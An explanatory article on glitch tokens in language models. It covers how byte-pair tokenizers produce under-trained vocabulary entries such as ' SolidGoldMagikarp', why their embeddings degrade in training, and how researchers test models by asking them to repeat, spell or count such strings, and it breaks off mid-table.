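# Glitch tokens and how to evaluate language models on strings they rarely saw in training

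## How text becomes tokens, and what a glitch token is

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that the model doesn't handle normally. The model may answer a question containing the token as if it were about something else, or write a different word when asked to repeat the token. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins (2023) reported this "previously undocumented failure mode" in OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Their best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading space is part of the token). When asked to repeat it, GPT-3 models wrote "distribute".

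Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens by accident. They were sorting tokens, the units of text that a model works with, into groups of related meaning, and a handful of odd strings kept turning up near the centre of groups where they did not belong. They then asked an instruction-following version of GPT-3 to repeat these strings, using twelve wordings of the request. Some replies were evasive ("I can't hear you"), others spelled out an unrelated word letter by letter, and a few were abusive, such as "You're a jerk" in response to "StreamerBot". ChatGPT turned " TheNitromeFan" into "182" and stalled on most of the odd strings.

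Some of these prompts also gave different replies on different runs at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each next token. At 0 it should always choose the highest-scoring one, so the same prompt should give the same reply. For " guiActiveUn", the replies "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" appeared about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several continuations had almost the same score, so tiny rounding errors in the arithmetic could decide between them.

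The models failed on specific strings, not on strange-looking strings in general. In Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words*, ChatGPT repeated "TheNitroFan" correctly but returned "182" for "TheNitromeFan". Watkins told Vice that changing one letter, or its case, was enough to stop the failure. When Futurism asked about "SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT explained the word "disperse", a synonym of the "distribute" that others had got. This is only one observation, but it fits a model that assigns one wrong meaning to the whole string better than it fits a model that garbles letters.

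By 14 February 2023 the failures had largely disappeared from ChatGPT, but not from the older GPT-3 model. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of glitch tokens in the later models GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. It also gives an example that a programmer could easily type by accident. When asked about "fort awesome", a model describes an icon library, but when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, it describes a game about building forts.

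### From text to a row in a table

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation or single bytes. The tokenizer then replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary, so the model receives numbers rather than letters. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, and GPT-3 uses the same one.

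The model then looks up each token number in a table. The table is a matrix E with V rows and d columns, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each one. Row i of E is the input embedding of token i, and it is what enters the model. In the smallest GPT-2 model, d is 768, so each token enters as a list of 768 numbers that were adjusted gradually during training.

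This step doesn't use a token's spelling. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is number 43453, and row 43453 isn't built from the letters S, o and l, or from the rows for " Solid" and "Gold". When the string appears in the input, the model must interpret it from what training put into that one row. "TheNitroFan" has no entry, so the tokenizer splits it into shorter and much more common pieces. The model can rely on what it has learned about those pieces, so this string can be safer even though it looks odder.

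### How a username gets its own token

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, nearly always with byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with single characters or bytes as tokens. It counts every pair of adjacent tokens in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, replaces the pair with that token throughout the text, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose.

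As an example, we use a very small body of text made of a few ordinary sentences and one forum log in which a user called "jomu" signs nine posts. The word "the" occurs 20 times, "that" 3 times, "job" twice and "jomu" 9 times. We count pairs only within words, and in a tie we choose the pair that comes earlier in the word.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h | 23 | th |
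| 2 | th + e | 20 | the |
| 3 | j + o | 11 | jo |
| 4 | jo + m | 9 (tied with m + u) | jom |
| 5 | jom + u | 9 | jomu |

After five merges the username is a single token, while the ordinary word "that" is still three pieces (th, a, t). All nine occurrences of "jomu" came from one log, but BPE counts occurrences regardless of how many documents they come from.

Real tokenizers show the same effect. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, could trace it exactly for StarCoder2, a family of open models for writing code, because its makers published the tokenizer's training text. Several very long tokens come from a single document that repeats placeholder Latin without spaces to show how long a Java variable name can be. Tokens such as "Ostschwizertütsch" come from a file of word-game solutions sorted by dialect. Land and Bartolo suggest capping how much any one document can add to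 the count of a pair.

So far this is only wasteful, but it becomes a problem if the developers train the model itself on different text. Suppose they decide that a log of signatures teaches a model nothing, and drop it. "jomu" stays in the vocabulary, which is already fixed, but no training text uses its row in the table, so the row never acquires a meaning. When a user types the name, the tokenizer still produces the single token, and the model receives that meaningless row of numbers.

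Rumbelow's explanation to Vice was that OpenAI built the tokenizer on raw web data but trained the model on a more curated selection. She rightly added that this did not explain the full extent of the weirdness, since it shows why a model might mishandle an unfamiliar token but not why it would respond with insults.

Later evidence supports the mismatch part of the account fairly well. For each model they studied, Land and Bartolo picked out roughly the 2% of the vocabulary that looked least trained, then used prompts to check which of those tokens the model could hardly be made to write. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose makers trained the tokenizer and model on the same dataset, failed on 10 of 993. The related Pythia 6.7B failed on 14. OLMo v1.7, which reuses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but was trained on different text, failed on 178. The models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled experiment,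 but their vocabularies are almost identical, and a more than tenfold gap is hard to explain without the mismatch.

Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a failure in GPT-J and Phi-2, two models that other organisations built with GPT-2's tokenizer, but did not confirm it in GPT-2.

### Where GPT-2's odd tokens came from

OpenAI has not published the text used to build the GPT-2 tokenizer, so the origins of its entries have to be inferred. But for many entries, the inferred origin is convincing.

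" SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", " Smartstocks", " RandomRedditorWithNo" and " davidjl" are usernames, the last one truncated, from a Reddit forum where members count towards infinity, one number per post. By early 2023 they had nearly reached five million. Watkins told Vice that six of the tokens belonged to people in the forum's top ten. Commenters on the original post, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, suggested a probable explanation. These users had each posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments containing only a number, which was enough repetition for their usernames to become tokens, but filtering for quality probably removed those comments from the text used to train the model. This is still a guess, though a good one, and OpenAI did not answer Vice's questions.

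Other entries come from online shop software. "InstoreAndOnline" is a piece of "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", and "catentry" belongs to a format for managing stock. Many more come from computer games. The LessWrong user Lao Mein searched OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, and published the results as *Glitch Token Catalog*. In OpenWebText, "UCHIJ" occurs only inside "UCHIJAAAA", a string in Minecraft crash reports. The token "@#&" occurs in 25 of the 20,610 files. In 24 of them, it appears one to four times as a censored swear word. The other file, a script for a Minecraft add-on, contains it more than 3,000 times.

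One strange family of tokens consists of "ÃÂ" repeated 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 times. Characters like these often appear in text that has been processed with the wrong character encoding. The run lengths double because once BPE has merged a pair into a token, it next merges two adjacent copies of that token. Runs of 16 or more occurred on only one website in the collection, in a few old comments that contained hundreds of thousands of these characters.

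Lao Mein's counts also cast some doubt on the filtering explanation. Several glitch tokens, including "EStreamFrame" and "assetsadobe", do not occur in OpenWebText at all, but many others occur in three, five or thirteen files. Lao Mein concludes that most were probably never filtered out. That may be right for GPT-2, but the most bizarre replies came from GPT-3, which was trained on different text. The effect on the model also depends on how often the token appeared in training, whatever the reason, so a token found in three files out of twenty thousand is hardly different from one that was removed.

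### Leftover fragments

BPE can produce odd entries even when no source is discarded, because it never removes a token. In the toy example, "jom" exists only as a step on the way to "jomu". After the fifth merge, the tokenizer turns every "jomu" into one token, so "jom" appears in the output only when the text contains those three letters followed by something other than u. Adding more forum logs to the training text would not help, since each further "jomu" would train the row for "jomu" and not the row for "jom". The earlier fragment "jo" still appears in the output because it is used in "job".

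GPT-2 numbers its tokens in the order in which BPE made them. " TheNitrome" is number 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" is number 42090, so BPE merged the shorter string into the longer one immediately after making it a token. Lao Mein had described this pattern in an earlier post, *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*. The token that led to the finding was " practition" (17629), which had puzzled earlier investigators because it looks like part of a common word. But " practitioners" (24068) and " practitioner" (32110) have their own tokens, which account for nearly all the occurrences. OpenWebText has only 13 examples of " practition" as a token, most of them misspellings, rare forms such as "practitioning", or words broken across a line.

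Lao Mein was puzzled that the tokenizer splits the misspelling " practitionerr" into " practition" and "err" rather than " practitioner" and "r". A BPE tokenizer applies its merges in the order it learned them, instead of looking for the longest entry that fits, and it learned "err" (number 8056) much earlier than " practitioner". A typing error can therefore produce a fragment that correct spelling never does, which matters when deciding which strings a user might plausibly enter.

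Some fragments cause fewer problems than others. GPT-2 handled " volunte", the start of "volunteer", normally, and Lao Mein attributes this to the fact that it appeared more often than the fragments that failed.

### Glitch, under-trained, unreachable, partial

*Glitch Tokens* (Raemon and CronoDAS, 2023) defines glitch tokens as those that "cause anomalous output". Tang and colleagues similarly count a token as a glitch token if the model fails a behavioural test on it. Whether a token qualifies therefore depends on the model and the test, and a stricter test will find more glitch tokens.

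An under-trained token is one that the model rarely or never met in training. Land and Bartolo reserve "untrained" for tokens with clear evidence that they never occurred. To establish that a token is under-trained, one has to count its occurrences in the training text or infer the count from the model's weights, because chatting with the model can't settle the question.

Writers often use "glitch token" and "under-trained token" interchangeably, but the two categories overlap heavily rather than completely. In most of the models that Land and Bartolo examined, between 5% and 50% of the tokens that looked least trained failed their prompting check. The check was strict, so some of the others may misbehave elsewhere, but too little training doesn't guarantee a noticeable failure. Nor is every glitch token rare. The token ".[" was on the early lists, yet *Glitch Token Catalog* finds it in 20,604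 of the 20,610 files of OpenWebText, so scarcity cannot be the cause of whatever goes wrong with it. An evaluator who treats the two terms as one will report harmless tokens as defects and look for the wrong remedy when a well-trained token fails.

An unreachable token is one that the tokenizer never produces from any text, so a user cannot trigger it by typing. The test is to convert the token to its string, run the string through the tokenizer, and see whether the same token comes out. Most failures come from configuration errors or from manually added entries that conflict with the merges. In Cohere's Command R models, for example, Land and Bartolo found more than 1,400 manually added emoji that the tokenizer could not produce, all of them clearly untrained. But some unreachable tokens do appear in training. OLMo's tokenizer has over 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks,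 many of which occurred in training, partly because a later version of the tokenizer software handled them differently.

Partial-byte tokens exist because many tokenizers run BPE on bytes. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses one byte for an English letter and two to four for most other characters, so a merge can stop partway through a character and leave a token that is not valid text by itself. Many vocabularies also contain entries for the byte values 0xF5 to 0xFF, which UTF-8 never uses. These entries are certain to be untrained, so they are a useful reference for what an untrained token looks like. The other partial-byte tokens may or may not be well trained. They need separate treatment because half a character cannot be written into a prompt for the model to repeat, and the test for unreachable tokens fails on them for the same reason.

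Rarity can also take two forms that don't involve a rare token. The first is a rare sequence of common tokens, such as "TheNitroFan", which ChatGPT handled without difficulty. The second is a common string in a rare context. For example, ".[" mostly appears where a sentence ends and a reference begins, especially in Wikipedia articles, and hardly ever in quotation marks in a request to repeat it. Rumbelow and Watkins found something similar when they ran the entire GPT-2 vocabulary through their repetition prompts. Of the 374 tokens that still caused trouble after two rounds of filtering, they classed about 133 as "truly weird" and the other 241 as "merely confused". Many of the latter were pieces of familiar words. Given "bsite", ChatGPT wrote "website", and given "ysics" it wrote "physics". ChatGPT had trouble writing "bsite" alone, although it could easily be prompted to write it as part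 of the longer word.

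## Why a model mishandles a token it rarely saw

A model has two lists of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. It uses the input embedding to read the token and the output embedding to score it as a candidate for the next token to write. Training changes the two embeddings by different rules, so a token that never occurs in the training text can end up with a separate defect in each. Both defects affect a request to repeat the token, because the model has to read the token and then write it.

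### The row that the model reads

At each training step, the model predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text. The loss measures how bad those predictions were. The training program then computes the gradient, which is how quickly the loss changes as each number in the model increases. It moves each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the move.

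Row i of the input table enters this calculation only if token i occurs in the batch. If it doesn't, changing the row would not change the loss, so the row's gradient is exactly zero. The only thing that can still change it is weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks weights slightly at every step to stop them growing too large. With decay strength λ, an unused row follows this rule:

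new row = (1 − ηλ) × old row

After T steps, the row has (1 − ηλ)^T of its starting length. If η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, each step multiplies the length by 0.99997, and after 100,000 steps about 5% of it is left (0.99997^100,000 ≈ e^−3 ≈ 0.05). Developers usually lower η during training, which slows the shrinking. If η averaged half that value, about 22% would remain. If developers don't apply weight decay to this table, the row keeps its random starting values.

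A few occurrences may not help much, because decay also shrinks what a row gains from them. With these constants, the gain from a single occurrence halfway through training shrinks to 22% of its original size by the end. A common token is updated at nearly every step, so decay doesn't have time to erase its gains.

Measurements of recent models fit this account. Land and Bartolo found that row length tracks training counts in OLMo. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compares the input rows of ordinary tokens with rows that no training text could have used, such as padding that rounds up the size of the table.

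| Model | Median length, never-trained rows | Median length, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.228 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.199 | 0.89 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 0.019 | 1.60 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 0 | 0.81 |

The reserved rows in MiniCPM5 have a length of exactly zero because someone set them to zero, not because they decayed. But that model also has 13 rows for byte values that cannot occur in valid text, with lengths between 0.03 and 0.33. Zhang, Tong and colleagues suggest that these rows started at a normal length and shrank without ever receiving a gradient. For the other three models, we can't tell from the final lengths alone how much of the shortness comes from decay and how much from a small starting value.

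Weight decay multiplies every number in a token's embedding row by the same factor, which shortens the row without changing its original, random direction. Most current models rescale each vector to a standard length before a layer processes it, so a shrunken row can still have a considerable effect on the first layer, but that effect is unrelated to the token's meaning.

### The row that the model writes with

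The output row is different, because it changes even when its token is absent. At each position, the model condenses the preceding text into a vector h. It scores token i by multiplying h with that token's output row e_i, number by number, and adding up the results: s_i = e_i · h. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

If t is the token that actually came next, the loss is

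L = −log p_t = −s_t + log Σ_j exp(s_j)

We can differentiate this with respect to s_i. The second term gives p_i, and the first gives −1 if i is the correct token and 0 otherwise. Writing y_i for that 1 or 0, the result is p_i − y_i. Since s_i = e_i · h, the gradient for the whole row is (p_i − y_i)h, and the training step is

new e_i = old e_i − η(p_i − y_i)h

For the correct token, p_i − 1 is negative, so its row moves towards h. Every other row moves away from h, in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. If a token is never the right answer, y_i is always 0, so its row only moves away from h.

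A vocabulary of four tokens from the earlier toy example illustrates this. The correct token is "the" at one position and "job" at the next, where the context vector is h′. "jomu" and its leftover fragment "jom" are never correct. The table shows the movement in units of η.

| Token | p, answer "the" | Movement | p, answer "job" | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.60 | +0.40h | 0.50 | −0.50h′ |
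| job | 0.30 | −0.30h | 0.40 | +0.60h′ |
| jomu | 0.06 | −0.06h | 0.06 | −0.06h′ |
| jom | 0.04 | −0.04h | 0.04 | −0.04h′ |

The rows for "the" and "job" each move towards one context and away from the other, which makes them distinct. The row for "jomu" has moved by −0.06(h + h′) and the row for "jom" by −0.04(h + h′), so both have moved in the same direction. In a real model the probabilities vary with context, so the directions match only approximately, but over billions of positions the rows of tokens that are never correct all acquire a large shared component. Land and Bartolo point out that this is useful to the model, which can give all these tokens very low scores at once by keeping a matching component in h. The push on each row is proportional to p_i, so it fades as the scores fall.

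MiniCPM5's 478 reserved tokens are an extreme case, because they all have exactly the same output row. The formula would produce this if the rows had started out identical. But someone evidently edited the input rows, so the developers may also have copied one output row into all 478 places. The identical rows are therefore only weak evidence for the formula.

The shared drift affects ordinary tokens too. *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) found that most of a model's embeddings can end up in a narrow cone, pointing in similar directions. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested whether rare tokens are responsible by training a small six-layer model on Wikipedia text with the rows of the rarest 20% of tokens frozen at their starting values. A measure of how evenly the embeddings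 spread out, where 1 is perfectly even, rose from 0.293 to 0.739 for the whole vocabulary. Predictions of frequent tokens improved very slightly, but those of rare tokens became much worse, as one would expect, because freezing a row also blocks the pull it gets when its token is correct.

Yu and colleagues then separated the gradient for a rare token into three parts: the pull towards contexts where the token is correct, the push away from contexts where a common token is correct, and the push away from contexts where another rare token is correct. Blocking only the push from other rare tokens left the evenness score at 0.317, hardly better than before. Blocking the push from common tokens cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, almost tenfold for rare tokens. This is direct evidence about cause, but it comes from a small model and from tokens that did occur in its training text.

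The formula leaves out how the optimiser rescales each step. In the toy table, the movements in each column add up to zero, as they always do because the probabilities add up to 1. The average of all the rows therefore cannot move under the formula, but researchers observe that it does. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, raise this against the "common enemy" explanation of Biś and colleagues (2021), in which each correct answer pushes all the other rows in one direction. They trace the drift to Adam, the optimiser that most developers of language models use. Adam divides each step by a running measure of how large that row's recent gradients were. This measure is small for rare tokens, so Adam enlarges their steps and the movements no longer cancel. When they made Adam use one averaged measure for the whole vocabulary, the mean row in their smallest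 model had a length of 0.11 after training on 20 billion tokens, compared with 2.14 under standard Adam. So for a token like "jomu", the push in the table may be tiny, but not after Adam rescales it.

Rare tokens may not be the only cause of the clustering. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) traces some of it to the attention mechanism itself. The strength of the clustering also varies between models. Among six large models in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B had about 60 times as much of it as the next-highest model. An evaluator shouldn't assume that the geometry of one model's rare tokens carries over to another.

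### When both tables are the same table

GPT-2 and some other models use tied embeddings, meaning that they use one table both to represent input tokens and to score possible output tokens. In a tied model, the row for a token that never appears in training still moves away from its starting value, because every training step adjusts it to make the token a less likely output. When a user types the token, the model receives a vector that training has adjusted only for that purpose. The vector also resembles those of other unused tokens, which makes them harder for the model to tell apart.

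When the input and output embeddings are separate tables, a rarely seen token's input row stays near its random starting value or shrinks, while only its output row drifts. The model's input for that token is then a more or less arbitrary vector.

A model may fail to repeat a token because it can't identify it or because it can't write it. *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins's follow-up to their first report, includes observations that suggest both happen. When asked to repeat certain long tokens, ChatGPT sometimes gave the beginning of the string and stopped where another glitch token began. It must have had some information about the spelling, so the problem there seems to be with writing. GPT-3 answered "Deity" when asked to repeat " Dragonbound", yet it wrote " Dragonbound" when asked to repeat the Japanese string "龍喚士". A faulty reading of " Dragonbound" can explain the first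 answer, but a blocked output row can't, since the model did produce the token.

### From an uninformative vector to a confident answer

After the lookup, the vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets every position take in information from earlier positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the result at each position separately. In the request "Please repeat back the string '…' to me", all the tokens around the string are well trained. The model can use them to predict that the reply should contain a short string, probably in quotation marks, but not which string it should be.

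Softmax still assigns probabilities that sum to 1 across the vocabulary, and decoding at temperature 0 selects the highest-scoring token, however weak the evidence for it. Unless training has taught the model to say it can't read a string, it will write some string that fits the rest of the prompt. This would explain why the substitutions appear without any sign of doubt.

The strings GPT-3 most often substituted for glitch tokens support this explanation. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of many thousands of replies contained " newcom", an ordinary token that starts the word "newcomer". "slaught", "senal" and "volunte" recurred less often. GPT-3 gave "slaught" for "GoldMagikarp", " Skydragon" and "SpaceEngineers", which have little in common except that they are glitch tokens. For "GoldMagikarp" it gave "slaught" when the request began "Could you please" and "senal" when it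 began "Can you please". This difference is what one would expect if the token contributed little and the reply depended mostly on the rest of the prompt. But two examples don't prove that the wording caused it, because the same prompt could give different replies on different runs.

This explanation must be incomplete, because the model replaced " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" with "182". If the rows were completely interchangeable, the same request would produce the same substitute for each token. Some difference between the rows must persist through the model's layers, even if that difference is meaningless.

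In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 7B Chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens at temperature 0, and it failed on 6,425. They then recorded the attention weights and MLP activations for these glitch tokens, and for an equal number of normal tokens that the model had repeated correctly, as it processed the prompt. The attention weights were mostly low and smoothly distributed for normal tokens, but much more scattered for glitch tokens. The MLP activations, compressed to two dimensions for plotting, formed a dense cluster for normal tokens and a loose scatter for glitch tokens.

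They also measured the gap between the two groups in each layer using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one distribution has to shift to match the other. The gap was largest in layers 19 to 31 of 32. Qwen and Mistral models gave similar results. In Qwen, attention weights for normal tokens fell mainly between 0 and 0.2, and those for glitch tokens mainly between 0.8 and 1. In Mistral the difference was smaller, with values around 0.5 and 0.7.

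Zhang, Meng and colleagues conclude that a small disturbance in the early layers grows as it passes through the model. That is possible, but they sorted the tokens by whether the final answer was right. Because the late layers determine the answer, their activations would differ between right and wrong answers whatever the original cause. Their definition of a glitch token is also broad. It covers 6,425 tokens, a fifth of the vocabulary, whereas Land and Bartolo's check confirmed only 20 in Llama 2 7B, so many of the 6,425 are probably not under-trained. Adjusting the activations made the models able to repeat about half of the failing tokens, on average over five models, which is better evidence that the activations matter.

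### The centre of the cloud, random directions and near-ties

Glitch tokens can lie close to the centroid, the average of all the embeddings, or far from it, depending on the model. Rumbelow and Watkins first suspected that they were the tokens closest to it. This fits GPT-J, where " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies 0.063 from the centroid, against an average of 1.003 for all tokens. It also fits the smallest GPT-2 model, where " TheNitrome" lies at 1.54 and the average is 3.39. But in GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2 model, " TheNitrome" is among the farthest tokens, at 3.32 against an average of 1.84, and the tokens nearest the centroid are very common ones such as " It" and " That".

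So closeness to the centre can't be the general cause. But within each of the three models, the odd tokens lie at nearly equal distances from the centre. In GPT2-xl, the 20 farthest tokens all lie between 3.32 and 3.34. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the farthest tokens are not mainly the known glitch tokens, and their distances range from 4.99 to 5.57. Equal distances don't prove that the tokens occupy the same place, but we would expect such a cluster from the training arithmetic. Its position relative to the centre would then depend on the model's starting values, whether its tables are tied and how far the other rows have moved.

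Closeness to the centre explains how Rumbelow and Watkins came across the tokens. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two vectors in unrelated directions are almost at right angles. Two typical GPT-J tokens, each about 1.0 from the centre, are therefore about √2 ≈ 1.4 apart, while a token at the centre is only about 1.0 from each of them. Because the central token is closer to nearly every token than ordinary tokens are to one another, it appears in many lists of nearest neighbours without being related to the tokens those lists are for. A commenter identified this as hubness, a known effect of high dimensions.

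Rumbelow and Watkins also wondered whether closeness makes a token harder to repeat. They gave the models three examples of a string followed by its copy, then a glitch token to copy.

| Model | Glitch tokens | Ordinary words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

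GPT2-xl did best on the glitch tokens, and it is the model in which they lie far from the centre. Distance from the centre may therefore make these tokens easier to handle, but this is only a hypothesis, because the comparison covers just three models, which also differ in size and in other ways. GPT-J copied every nonsense string, so neither the strangeness of the glitch tokens nor a general weakness at copying explains its failures on them.

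An untrained input row can also be thought of as a random direction. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the model can tell them apart even though neither has a meaning. Each might happen to lie slightly closer to the region that later layers associate with some word, and the model would then return that word consistently. This could explain the substitutes "distribute" and "182". The explanation fits models with separate input and output tables better than models with tied tables, where unused rows share a direction. The measured row lengths support the premise that never-trained rows stay near their starting values, but the step from a random direction to a particular word is conjecture. One test would be to replace a glitch token's row in an open model with a new random vector of the same length. If the explanation is right,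 the token should still fail, but with a different substitute.

The best available guess is that replies vary at temperature 0 because the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, so small rounding differences can change which one ranks first. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of additions can change from run to run. In one common 16-bit format, the representable numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so scores of 20.03 and 20.05 round to the same value. The two replies to " guiActiveUn", "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana", share their first two words. The near-tie would have to be between " not" and " a", and a different choice there would change the rest of the reply.

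An uninformative token would plausibly leave several continuations with similar scores, but Rumbelow and Watkins report only that the replies varied. They did not measure the gap between the scores or report how often replies to ordinary strings vary. An evaluator who can see token probabilities could test the explanation by comparing the two highest scores where the replies diverge.

### The same token in GPT-2 and GPT-J

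The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" is in the vocabulary of GPT-2, GPT-J and Phi-2, which share a tokenizer but were trained on different text. Land and Bartolo confirmed the failure only in GPT-J and Phi-2, which suggests that an odd vocabulary entry is not enough to cause it.

The two later models also have more confirmed tokens, with 103 in Phi-2 and 200 in GPT-J, compared with 49 in GPT-2 Medium and 67 in GPT2-xl. Land and Bartolo think this is probably because the later models' training data differed more from the tokenizer's data.

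The examples that Land and Bartolo list for GPT-2 are all leftover fragments of longer tokens: "InstoreAndOnline", "reportprint", " externalToEVA", " RandomRedditor" and "embedreportprint". Such fragments stay under-trained even when the training text contains the longer string. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a complete token, so it should fail only in a model whose training text lacked that string. The centroid distances are consistent with this. In both GPT-2 models that Rumbelow and Watkins examined, the fragment " TheNitrome" is among the most extreme tokens, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" is not among the 20 or so that they print for either model. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is the fifth closest token to the centre.

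This comparison has some weaknesses. Land and Bartolo picked their examples by hand, partly for readability. They tested only a shortlist of the tokens that looked least trained, so " SolidGoldMagikarp" may have gone unflagged in GPT-2 because they never tested it, not because it passed. GPT-2 also ties its input and output embedding tables, while the other two models keep them separate. Still, if the token missed the shortlist because it looked trained enough, that supports the same explanation, and it is difficult to see how tying alone would spare the complete token but not the fragments.

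### " petertodd", which gave themes and not noise

The explanation so far predicts that a model's replies to a rarely seen token will be unrelated to what the token refers to. The hardest case for this view is " petertodd". (It is also a real person's name, but the outputs are not information about him.) *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* collects GPT-3's responses to the token, many of them violent or disturbing, and says that it offers little analysis of them. Villains and tyrants recurred in the replies. Asked to complete a list of word equations such as "'bravery' = 'soldier' − 'coward'" at temperature 0, GPT-3 gave " petertodd" as "'antagonist' − 'protagonist'" and, in another attempt, as "'dictator' − 'president'". A third attempt gave "'reference' − 'word'", which doesn't fit that theme.

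Consistent output alone doesn't show that the token had a meaning. Its embedding row is fixed, so even a random direction would affect the layers the same way every time. If that direction happened to lie near the words for villains, the model would write about villains whenever a story or poem left room for them. The prompts can't be the only cause, though, because another glitch token, " Leilan", led to stories about a benevolent goddess.

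Some of what GPT-3 associates with " Leilan" may instead come from a small amount of training. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces the name to the game Puzzle & Dragons, where Leilan is one of a group of goddesses based on mythological Chinese constellations. A random direction would be very unlikely to match that origin. More plausibly, GPT-3's training text contained a few mentions of the character, enough to give the row a rough theme but not enough to let the model repeat the name. Because the name is distinctive, even a few mentions would all have pulled the row the same way, whereas the name of another goddess in the group, Haku, also appears in other contexts. " petertodd" may have picked up its associations similarly. On this account, the token is under-trained but not untrained, which is consistent with the arithmetic because a row with a handful of updates is still short and poorly defined,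 but no longer random.

The pattern may look stronger than it is because investigators tried 133 strange tokens and wrote most about the ones with the most striking replies. To judge how unusual " petertodd" was, someone would need to give many glitch tokens the same prompts and have readers sort the replies by theme without knowing which token produced them.

GPT-J doesn't seem to have the same associations with " petertodd", but its training text and random starting values both differed from GPT-3's, so either could explain the difference. Training the same model twice on the same text with different starting values would distinguish the explanations, because themes learned from the text should appear in both runs, unlike accidental ones. The question may remain unanswered for GPT-3 itself. OpenAI had not published its embeddings, and the follow-up post, *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, already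 describes "the final days of open GPT-3 research".

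## Choosing the test that counts as a failure

The number of glitch tokens found in a model depends heavily on the test. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 failing tokens in Llama 3 8B, about 0.4% of its 128,256 entries. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues counted 22,026 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or 17.17% of a vocabulary of the same size. Differences between the two models are unlikely to explain a 40-fold gap.

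### Repeating, spelling and counting

Researchers ask a model to repeat a string, to spell it letter by letter, or to count its characters.

Repetition is the test closest to the defects that too little training leaves in a token's embeddings, because a model can copy a token as a unit without knowing its letters. Land and Bartolo use only repetition, as does *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024). But a model can fail this test on a token it knows well. It may refuse to repeat an offensive word, complete a fragment into a familiar word, or translate a foreign word into English. It may also drop a leading space, which Land and Bartolo often saw after a quotation mark, even with normal tokens.

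To spell a token, the model must also know its letters. It never sees them, so it has to learn them indirectly, for example from text in which someone spells a word out. Google researchers found that models without access to letters can spell almost perfectly if they are large enough, and the post *The “spelling miracle”* takes its title from this finding. *The Strawberry Problem* (2025) followed the ability across 19 character-level tasks and found that it develops slowly. *TASE* (2025) tested more than 30 models on tasks about tokens and characters, and even the strongest did much worse than people. Those models are no longer current, but Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) still write in *SubTokenTest* that language models struggle to count letters.

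A misspelling is therefore weak evidence of a glitch token. GPT-3.5 Turbo once spelled "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", and "hierarchy" is hardly a rare word.

Counting characters is harder still, because the model has to know the letters and then count them. Llama 2 7B Chat gave 7 as the length of "Bitmap", and the 13B version gave 11 for "findViewById", which has 12 characters. Both answers are off by one, which looks more like bad counting than a failure to recognise the string. The length test can also miss glitch tokens. Most tokens are short, so a model that knows nothing about a token will sometimes guess its length correctly.

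### What a broad definition collects

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied all three tests to seven models, which used three vocabularies with 182,517 entries in total. Each prompt gave three solved examples ("Hello", "215" and a run of punctuation), then the string under test. It also supplied the start of the answer, such as "Of course! Here is the repeated string", to discourage refusals. The researchers ran each experiment five times at temperature 0.

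A token t scored 1 for each test that the model passed and 0 for each one it failed. Its glitch score was

C(t) = −(repetition + spelling + length)

A token that passed all three tests scored −3. Li and colleagues set the threshold at −2, so a token that failed even one test counted as a glitch token. They found 7,895 glitch tokens, but they attribute this total to the repetition test in one place and to failure on any of the three tests in another.

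Three of the researchers sorted the tokens by appearance, first separately and then together. The table shows the shares for three of the models.

| Type of token | Example | text-davinci-003 (GPT-3) | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
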